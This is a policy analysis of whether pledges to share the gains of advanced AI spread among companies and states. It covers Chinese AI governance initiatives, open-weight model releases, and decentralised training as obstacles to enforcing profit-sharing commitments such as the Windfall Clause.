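The United Nations Global Compact, a broader code of corporate conduct, has a similar record. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, 2015) compared members with non-members among almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did better on superficial measures, such as having a policy, and worse on the costly ones that affect human rights and the environment. *Business as Usual* (Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used loan records from the euro area to study banks that had promised to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero. These banks did not cut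 lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than banks that had made no such promise.

Comparing members with non-members can hide norm diffusion. Suppose members of a scheme cut their pollution by 30% and non-members, copying them, cut theirs by 25%. A researcher who compares the two groups will credit the scheme with a cut of only 5 percentage points, even though most of its effect was on outsiders. The bank study could in principle have missed such an effect. This is less plausible for the Global Compact, because outsiders would have had to copy costly reforms that members themselves were neglecting.

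The Giving Pledge is closer to a promise to share a windfall. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010 to persuade billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) found that 32 of the Americans who signed in 2010 were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. Eight of the 22 American signers who had died had kept the promise. The institute, which campaigns against inequality, did not track a comparison group of billionaires who never signed.

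About 250 individuals and couples had joined by then, out of some 3,000 billionaires worldwide, so the pledge never came near a third of them. Some signs suggest it influenced people who hadn't signed. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has never signed, but in 2022 he told CNN that he would give away most of his fortune. His former wife, MacKenzie Scott, had signed in 2019 and quickly given away billions, which may have made his silence more awkward. Musk signed in 2012 but is still better known for avoiding traditional philanthropy than for practising it.

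### Safety commitments in Seoul and China

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax. By the end of 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. These included all the leading American signatories, though xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu were not on METR's list.

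DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, had not signed in Seoul. In December 2024 they and fifteen other Chinese companies, including Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under government supervision. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about what the models could do. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Scott Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment found that the two sets of commitments had a good deal in common.

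This could be norm diffusion, since firms that had stayed out of the Seoul agreement accepted much of its content seven months later. But the Chinese government was already tightening its own AI rules, and a company invited to sign by a body close to its regulator would find it hard to refuse. The Chinese text also left out the most demanding promise made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds.

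A better example is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had not signed in Seoul. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, that set thresholds for severe dangers. It did what the Seoul signatories had promised to do before several of them had done it. However, publishing a framework takes little effort and shows little about whether a laboratory would stop work on a model that crossed one of its thresholds.

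### The electricity pledge

In March 2026 seven companies promised President Trump that their data centres would not push up household electricity bills. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* names them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation, pay for the grid upgrades their data centres needed, and pay for the power brought online for them even if they did not use it.

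Anthropic did not sign the pledge. It had already made a similar promise in February, to pay for grid upgrades and cover price increases that its data centres caused, so the pledge cannot have caused that promise. Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so their pledges cover part of its electricity use regardless of its own policy.

Government pressure explains the behaviour of both groups fairly well. Two months before the ceremony, the administration had intervened in PJM, the largest American electricity market, to make technology companies pay for the power plants they needed. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) described companies "keen to avoid conflict with the administration", and noted that the pledge contained no specific new policies and left state and local regulators to set the rates. Jeff Jakubiak, an energy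 lawyer, still expected it to lead to more generation than companies would otherwise have built. If pressure was the cause, a president with the power to harm an industry got quick results from most of it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to demand sharing, but it is little evidence about the effect of norms.

### Musk's shares for American children

The closest thing to a sharing norm in action came in October 2026. After Anthropic announced its fund on Sunday the 18th, Musk responded, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," and later added, "This is what I will be doing." About 15 hours after Anthropic's announcement, he offered American children one SpaceX share each (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*). The gift was worth a little over $10.5 billion, or about 1% of Musk's holdings in the company, according to Goswami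 (2026) in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*.

Given Musk's replies, the timing was probably not a coincidence, though he might have given shares away eventually anyway. In July, three months before Anthropic's fund existed, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had promised one share each to about 2 million children through Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for Americans under 18. SpaceX's leaders therefore already had a model for the gift.

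The Treasury had also just begun, on 30 September, to allow gifts of stock to Trump Accounts, which Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, suggested as one reason for the burst of generosity. Donors can deduct the full market value of their shares without paying tax on the gains. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace's *Who will Anthropic and Elon Musk's philanthropic plans benefit?* (2026) that giving $10 billion through a charitable vehicle could save Musk about $7 billion in tax. On her figures, the gift would cost him about $3 billion, and it would also bring him good publicity.

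Politicians had been asking for public ownership for months. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) reported that in June Trump was preparing to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks about such a deal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* adds that OpenAI had been discussing a gift of 1% to 5% of its stock with White House officials for more than a year. The 5% figure was therefore being discussed well before Anthropic chose it. Companies that fear the same law may make similar offers without copying one another.

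Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, described the gift as the latest attempt by AI leaders to win over a sceptical public. On 25 November SpaceX (2026) committed one newly issued share to every "currently active" Trump Account, and Musk said he would match it. The next day he promised another share every year, according to Lin (2026) in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*. The larger promise might suggest that publicity was not his only motive.

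The White House counts nearly 70 million Trump Accounts. The two shares are worth about $255 per child, or almost $18 billion if all the accounts qualify, which is roughly a quarter of what Anthropic's fund held that week. The company's half dilutes existing shareholders by about 0.5%. With Musk's half, children would own about 1% of SpaceX, and ten further annual gifts would add roughly 5%. But the government opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, and SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed count as active. If only the other 10 million or so qualified, the gift would be worth about $2.5 billion.

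Most of this has yet to happen. Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026) reported that SpaceX was due to transfer its shares in December 2026, subject to approvals, and that Musk cannot transfer his until the restrictions on selling his stock end in June 2027. Nobody has explained how the annual gift would work. Google, Meta and Microsoft had made no comparable promise by early December. Musk's example did not visibly change Anthropic's plans either. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reported that the company did not say whether it would give its shares directly to the public.

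The most likely explanation for the original promise seems to be rivalry with Anthropic and a favourable tax rule. But Musk disputed only how an AI company should share its gains, and he has since said that giving people "stakes in the future economy" is "the way". People often argue like this when they have accepted a norm's basic premise. If Musk has, he has accepted only that Americans should own part of AI companies.

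### When one firm's retreat loosens the rest

Norms can also collapse. In Granovetter's model, suppose all ten laboratories are sharing and the one that was willing to share alone stops. The laboratory that required nine others to share now sees only eight, so it stops too. The one that required eight then sees seven and stops, and this continues until no laboratory is sharing.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, grew to more than 120 banks with about 40% of the world's banking assets. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, the other five of the six largest American banks had left by 7 January 2025, and the alliance shut down that October. The banks may have been reacting to politics more than to each other, because Republican officials had threatened members with antitrust action and Trump had just won the presidency. The landmine treaty also weakened in 2025, when five European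 countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave, mainly because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version no longer committed it to pause regardless of what other developers did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

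It is hard to show that this decision loosened anyone else's commitments, because rivals had already left themselves room to loosen them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. When several companies adopt that position, the least careful developer can lower the standards of all the others, even if it never made a pledge itself.

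Sharing pledges have not unravelled this way so far. OpenAI gave up its profit cap in October 2025, and a year later Anthropic promised more than it had before. The main danger may come later, when a leading company has to start paying while its rivals keep all their gains.

### Why safety norms may travel further

A company has selfish reasons to want its rivals to be careful. Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm lowered other firms' share prices, and that this effect shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. An AI disaster could likewise bring regulation or public anger on every laboratory, so each has reason to press the careless ones to improve. A rival that keeps all its profits does much less harm to its competitors, though it might provoke a tax that they would also have to pay.

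Safety practices are also easier to observe. Outsiders can check this year whether a laboratory has published a framework and tested its models, and criticise it next year if it stops. Nobody can check whether a company will give away a windfall until it has one. By then the company may depend very little on the customers, employees and politicians whose disapproval enforces a norm. Suppose breaking a norm would cost a company $20 billion in lost business and goodwill. That would deter it from scrapping a safety programme that costs $100 million a year, but not from keeping the $488 billion a year that a signatory would owe in the Windfall Clause's main example.

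Governments are also more likely to turn safety norms into law than norms about sharing gains. Every country has reason to want the AI used on its territory to be safe, but the winner's home country has much less reason to require the winner to share with foreigners.

On the other hand, safety can be a heavy burden on a company during the race, whereas a sharing pledge is a relatively light one until the company wins. Promises to share may therefore spread faster than promises to slow down, even if no sharing ever follows. Anthropic's two decisions in 2026 fit this pattern. In February it dropped a safety commitment that might have forced it to stop while its rivals continued, and in October it committed 5% of its shares to a fund that does not yet have to pay anyone.

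## What the Chinese state and Chinese laboratories have offered

China's government has promised since 2023 to share AI with the rest of the world, and Chinese laboratories give away some of the strongest downloadable models. People use the word "sharing" for three different things. A laboratory can share access to a model by publishing it. A government can share capacity by providing training, equipment and technical standards that help other countries use AI or build their own. Either can share profits or control by handing over money, stock or votes. China has offered a good deal of access and some capacity, but no Chinese developer or official body is known to have promised outsiders a share of the profits.

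A poor country could receive the first two and still end up worse off. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI may close a familiar route out of poverty, industrialising by offering cheap labour. Free models and better-trained engineers would help Kenya use AI, but they might not make up for the wages that new factories would have paid.

### What the official texts require

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the earliest of the main texts, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in 2023. It introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest the following". The proposals include equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, and making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". The Initiative does not specify who should publish which technologies.

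In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that China had sponsored, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that it had more than 140 sponsors and American support. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even the sponsors have no legal duty to follow it. Most of its paragraphs begin with "encourages" or "calls upon". It encourages richer countries to transfer technology only "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse, and it leaves out military AI. Its most definite instruction is for the UN Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties of developing countries.

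The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good". Its thirteen points mostly list things that "we need to" do. It encourages leading countries to set up joint laboratories, run training programmes and help build data sets. It also supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", but doesn't define "sensitive". A government that kept the first transformative AI to itself on security grounds could plausibly claim to be following the plan.

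President Xi Jinping was more specific at the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. A plan that Chinese government departments issued the same day also covers data, computing power and open-source software, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

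Xi called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom", which is close to one of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments for including everyone. That idea could also support sharing the profits, but Xi used it to argue for cooperation and training.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious offer is a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai and operate outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing ceremony.

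More countries joined over the summer, including Vietnam and Iran. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members by 9 November.

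The organisation may not legally exist yet, because its agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China ratified first, with the NPC Standing Committee's decision of 6 November, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and no other country was known to have ratified by early December.

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article (2026). WAICO's functions are to match AI suppliers with buyers, help members build capacity, coordinate standards and strategies, support open-source development, and work with the UN and other bodies. These functions cover only civilian AI, so they would not apply to a military project that reached transformative AI first.

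A council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting. At least two thirds of the members must attend. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 members, but he seems to have rounded down. The quorum would be 20, and two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision would take 14 votes if everyone present voted. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough.

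Those 18 states probably could not order a winner to share. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day issue legally binding principles, but its listed functions are about coordination and matching buyers with sellers, and it would be a stretch to read into them a power to take companies' profits. Any member that objected could also leave on a year's notice, owing only what it already owed.

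The clearest duty in any of these texts is for each WAICO member to pay an annual contribution to the organisation's budget. The council will set the amount using the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and may also consider a country's level of development and capacity to pay. China's contribution could therefore rise somewhat if AI made it much richer, but the money would fund the organisation's own work.

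WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves, so a Chinese laboratory that wanted to share a windfall could give money to WAICO. Magliveras describes nothing in the agreement that would require a laboratory to do so. Kenya's officials will be able to vote on what WAICO does, but people in Kenya have no more claim on a Chinese windfall than on an American one.

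### What the laboratories give away

The five best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models have different owners, but all have published models that outsiders can run and alter.

| Laboratory | Owners | Release record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund paid for it | Published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use |
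| Alibaba | Public shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Publishes many Qwen models, but kept its largest 2025 model closed |
| Moonshot | Founders and private investors, including Alibaba | Kept its early models closed, then published Kimi K2 in July 2025 |
| Zhipu | Public shareholders since January 2026, with state funds among its backers | Published GLM-4.5 in July 2025 under the MIT licence |
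| MiniMax | Public shareholders since January 2026 | Published M1 and M2 in 2025 under permissive licences |

These releases are valuable because a firm in Nairobi can build a product on DeepSeek's R1 without asking permission or paying a fee, and DeepSeek cannot practically take the model back. But a licence covers only the model released. It does not oblige the developer to publish its next model or share its earnings.

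Running a large model also costs money. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so it would take 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to store the parameters. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the hardware would cost about $450,000. Most users in poor countries would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model, though competition between hosts should keep the price down.

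Liang told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that DeepSeek would not become closed-source, because building a strong technical ecosystem mattered more. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has given a more commercial reason: people who use the company's free models may rent its cloud computers to run them. Both are reasons to publish models while doing so helps the company, and neither man promised to continue if it stopped helping.

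Alibaba has already held back some of its best work. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, only through its own services. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but the company openly released its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success had drawn users to open ones. Both companies seem to have treated openness as a business decision they could revise.

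A laboratory that is behind gives up little by publishing its model, since customers who want the best one were going elsewhere anyway, and free copies win it users and reputation. A leading laboratory would be giving away its lead. Openness therefore has the same weakness as a voluntary sharing pledge, because those who are not winning give up the least by it. A separate question is who would owe anything once a winning model is public.

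The government could also stop laboratories from releasing open-weight models. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It has so far encouraged open-weight models, but it could apply similar controls to a model it considered strategically important.

### What Chinese law lets a company give

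O'Keefe and colleagues argued in detail that American law permits the Windfall Clause, but gave Chinese law only a short section. Their definition of a signatory does not exclude Chinese firms, and Chinese law has since become somewhat more favourable. The Company Law that took effect in July 2024 requires companies to consider the interests of employees, consumers and the wider public, and encourages them to join public-benefit activities. A director who approved a large gift would have some statutory support, though the law does not specify how large a gift may be.

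Chinese tax law is also fairly generous. A company can deduct donations of up to 12% of its annual profit if it gives through an approved charity or government body, and it can carry any excess forward for three years. A firm that owed money under the Windfall Clause would stay below that limit until its profits reached about 2.4% of world output. Above that, it would pay tax on part of what it gave away.

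Chinese law is stricter than American law about publicly promised gifts. Under the Charity Law, if a donor promises a gift through the media and does not deliver it, the charity or other recipient can sue. The donor can be excused if its finances have seriously worsened, which is unlikely for a company that has just earned a windfall. An announcement like Anthropic's might therefore be easier to enforce in China if it named a recipient.

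Sending the money abroad would be harder. China controls large transfers of currency out of the country, and its charities must follow official approval or filing procedures when working with foreign organisations. Even with a signed contract, a Chinese laboratory would still need the government's cooperation to pay a global distributor.

Some of the companies could make the promise from outside mainland China. The parent companies of Alibaba and MiniMax are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so Cayman law would govern whether their directors could sign it. The distributor could ask for international arbitration of disputes, because China belongs to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. A Chinese court may refuse to enforce an award that it finds contrary to public policy, and a transfer of hundreds of billions of dollars to foreigners would invite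 that argument.

### When the state asks companies to share

The Chinese government can get companies to share their wealth without a signed commitment. In August 2021 Xi called for "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality that treated private giving as a way to spread wealth alongside wages and taxes. Within days Tencent, the owner of WeChat, set aside 50 billion yuan for it, on top of 50 billion it had committed to social projects in April. Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan, then about $15.5 billion, by 2025. Spread over five years, Alibaba's pledge came to around 13% a year of the profit it had reported for its previous financial year, a larger share than the Windfall Clause would take from a firm earning 2% of world output.

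Officials insisted that the donations were voluntary. Alibaba had reason to be cautious, because regulators had fined it 18.2 billion yuan that April for abusing its market position and had stopped the share sale of its sister company, Ant, a few months earlier. The episode suggests that Beijing could get a large share of a laboratory's profits without a pledge, a contract or a new tax. Xi returned to the theme in February 2025, telling a meeting of entrepreneurs, including Liang, that those who got rich first should help others prosper.

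State direction avoids the selection problem because a company cannot opt out by declining to sign, and state pressure is likely to grow as the company gets richer. But the government chooses the recipients. Alibaba's money was for causes such as rural development, small businesses and insurance for gig workers, almost all of them in China, and some of it was hard to distinguish from ordinary investment. If a Chinese laboratory reached advanced AI first, state direction might spread the gains among the sixth of the world's people who live in China, while everyone else's share would depend on the government's foreign policy.

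It would also fail if the state itself controlled the winning AI, because nobody could pressure the Chinese government into giving as it pressured Alibaba.

### Generosity or influence

On a favourable view, China has offered the global South more than its rivals have. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) described Chinese open models as an appealing and often cheaper alternative to American ones, especially in the developing world. The leading American models are mostly closed. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative in which selected partners secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is open to any state. Anthropic's fund holds far more money than 5,000 training places could cost, but the company has not said who will get it, so a minister in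 Lusaka could reasonably prefer a model that her engineers can download today.

Critics see these offers as a bid for influence. A contributor to a commentary by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, called China's attempt to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful", but warned against dismissing it. SESEC compared WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and left open whether WAICO's members would adopt Chinese-led standards. In the speech carried by LINE Today, Li offered to share China's "technological products", and a platform that matches buyers with suppliers could help Chinese companies sell them.

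China also uses the official texts to ask for things it wants. The 2023 Initiative opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which is how Beijing describes American limits on chip exports. When the UN adopted the 2024 resolution, China's ambassador thanked the United States for its help and then attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

Both views fit what China is doing now. A weather-warning system saves the same lives whether China supplied it out of kindness or to win votes at the UN. The views differ about what China would do after winning, when it might no longer need the goodwill. Both predict that China will deliver all 5,000 training places, so we would learn little about which view is right if it did.

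Help that requires China to give something up would be better evidence that it wants more than influence. China could keep supporting countries that vote against it or buy American systems, or let WAICO's matching platform recommend foreign suppliers on equal terms. It could also propose an amendment tying members' contributions to their companies' AI profits. China would probably owe more than any other member under that amendment, so a government interested only in influence would have little reason to accept it.

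The laboratories may provide evidence sooner, since the best Chinese models already score close to the best American ones on some tests. If a Chinese laboratory takes a clear lead and still publishes its best model, with the government's consent, the favourable view will look much stronger. If it instead keeps the model to itself, countries that relied on free Chinese models will have only the older versions they have already downloaded.

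## When advanced AI has no single owner

Sharing pledges assume that one developer owns the winning AI and grows rich from it. Both assumptions may be false if the developer publishes the model's trained parameters (its "weights"), or if hundreds of strangers trained the model together. To enforce a pledge, a court needs to know who owes the money, what event made it due and how much it comes to. Under the Windfall Clause, a signatory owes a set fraction of its profits once they pass 0.1% of world output, so a court can work out all three from the company's accounts. It can't do this for a model that belongs to everybody, because no such accounts exist.

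Even when every owner can be found, dividing the profits among them can leave none of them obliged to share. Suppose everyone who profits from an AI has signed the clause, and their combined profits equal 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion if world output is $120 trillion.

| Firms sharing the profits equally | Each firm earns | Total owed under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion |
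| 2 | $1.2 trillion | $22 billion |
| 5 | $480 billion | $18 billion |
| 20 | $120 billion | $0 |

The clause counts subsidiaries together so that a signatory cannot avoid paying by splitting itself up, but it counts independent firms separately. Low payments are partly reasonable in this case, since twenty rich companies are less dangerous than one that is twenty times richer. But people who lose their jobs to the AI are out of work no matter how many firms share the profits.

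### When the leader publishes its model

A company that publishes the leading model's weights is easy to identify in a lawsuit, and any pledge it has signed still binds it. But it may have no windfall to share, because anyone with enough chips can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. If OpenAI published its leading model this way, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would also be worth much less.

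The gains go to users and to the firms that run the model for them, who may never have promised to share them. A developer could require payment in the model's licence, but it would struggle to enforce this against users it cannot see. The amount owed would also be hard to calculate. A bank that uses a free model to answer customers saves money, but its accounts don't separate the model's contribution from that of its staff and software. If a student learns chemistry from the same model, the benefit doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

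A company with a large cloud business is a partial exception. If Alphabet had signed the clause, published its best model and earned very large profits from renting out computers to run it, those profits would count towards its windfall. A laboratory that sells only access to its models would have no such income.

A leader probably won't publish its best model while it is ahead. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a developer choosing between an open model, which outsiders help to improve, and a closed one. When the two are equally valuable, a small improvement in the model's quality makes staying closed the better choice. A rival close behind is therefore more likely to publish, and its free model would still shrink the leader's profits and any share of them the leader had pledged.

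### Models trained by strangers

People use "decentralised training" to mean two things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that a large company can spread one training run over several data centres, or a community can train a model over the internet. Only the second removes the single owner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a system that can train across distant data centres over ordinary internet connections. Google would still be a single owner that a court could name, however many data centres it used.

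Training over the internet is hard because the machines normally have to exchange updates after every batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take 5,000 years to train that way over home connections. Newer methods let each participant work alone for a while and then send a compressed summary of the changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and exchanged them in 70 seconds. At least 70 participants contributed. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

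These participants were hardly hobbyists. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent (Cruz, *Orion-100B*), and the network rewarded them for their work. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reduced the hardware each participant needed by giving each machine only a slice of the model. Its Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. It was 63% as efficient as training on data-centre chips.

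The table compares these runs with the training run for Grok 4, the largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate. The figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B use the standard approximation of six computing operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

| Model | Who trained it | Computing operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone who joined | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times more |
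| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times more |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times more |
| Marin 535B (planned) | One project, in public | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 185 times more |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | |

Developers have started or planned larger decentralised models. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but Cruz's team stopped training it after two days to save money, when it had processed a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a model ten times the size of Orion-100B, on the network that had produced Covenant-72B. No finished version was known by early December.

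Marin, which began at Stanford, is an open project but not a decentralised one. Its developers publish their code, data and failures as they go, but they train the model on 11 large Nvidia systems, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the computing power came from a gift by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori. A court could easily find the organisations behind Marin, but they are giving the results away and have no windfall in prospect.

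Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued from the end of 2025, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, some months after the Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to catch up this decade. It expects engineers to solve most technical problems, but doubts that the networks can gather enough chips.

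Past projects suggest how large such a network could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was the largest collaborative computing project ever. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI chips could train a model with six times Grok 4's computation. But if the computation used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, it would pass that level little more than a year after Grok 4. Large networks are also less efficient. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

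A training method that needs less computation could change this estimate. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, or roughly half of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Covenant-72B used about three times as much as Magic did. With Magic's method, its participants might have produced a base model as good as a leading Chinese laboratory's, though they would still have needed the further training that makes a model useful for work. But a company with such a method has good reason to keep it secret, and a frontier laboratory that discovered it would benefit too. A community-trained model is therefore more likely to come after the first advanced AI than to be the first.

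If one did come first, it would not necessarily be free. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own the model collectively and to keep its value within their network. No participant holds all the weights, so nobody can simply copy the model and give it away. If such a network earned $2.4 trillion and divided it equally among 330 contributors, each would receive about $7.3 billion, which is too little for any of them to owe anything under the Windfall Clause, even if all had signed it.

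A plaintiff could probably find somebody to sue. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, runs both the program that decides which machines may join and the services that store copies of the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reported that Covenant-72B's developer left the Bittensor network in April 2026, alleging that its co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled it. The next day, The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported that Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments to developers. If the allegation is true, Steeves would be an obvious person to sue.

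American judges have also been willing to treat a network with no single owner as a group that can be sued. In 2023 a federal court in California entered judgment against Ooki DAO, a trading platform that its token holders ran by vote. The following year another judge there let a lawsuit proceed which claimed that large investors in Lido, a cryptocurrency service, were partners in it and shared its liabilities. But those cases were about financial regulations, which apply whether or not anyone has agreed to them. A sharing pledge is voluntary, so even a court that could identify every member of a network would have no promise to enforce if the members had never made one.

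### Many firms and a shared base

Advanced AI might also develop from a public base to which many companies contribute. Something similar has happened with llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on ordinary computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) finds that companies contribute to it largely to strengthen their position in hardware markets, for instance by adding code that makes models run well on their own chips.

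Suppose one firm publishes a base model, a second trains it further on medical records, a third writes the software that runs it cheaply, and a fourth sells the result to hospitals. The fourth may collect most of the money because it has the customers, even if it contributed least to the technology. A court could name any of the four as the developer, but a pledge that took effect when its signer "developed transformative AI" would probably bind none of them, since each could say that it had built only a part. A pledge based on profits would work better because it would apply to the fourth firm, if that firm had signed and its profits were large enough, without anyone having to decide who invented what.

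### Where the money goes when the weights are free

Open release may share the gains better than any pledge. Suppose a clinic in Nairobi values an AI service at $10, and the service costs $1 to run. A company with the only such model charges $6 and makes $5 in profit. If the model's weights are free, competition can push the price down to about $1, which saves the clinic that $5. A company that signed the Windfall Clause and had profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them, or 50 cents of the $5, and the clinic would share that 50 cents with the rest of the world.

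This helps only people who can use the model. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, distinguish an open licence from real access, which also requires data, computing power and expertise. No AI system had yet met the formal standard they examine for digital public goods.

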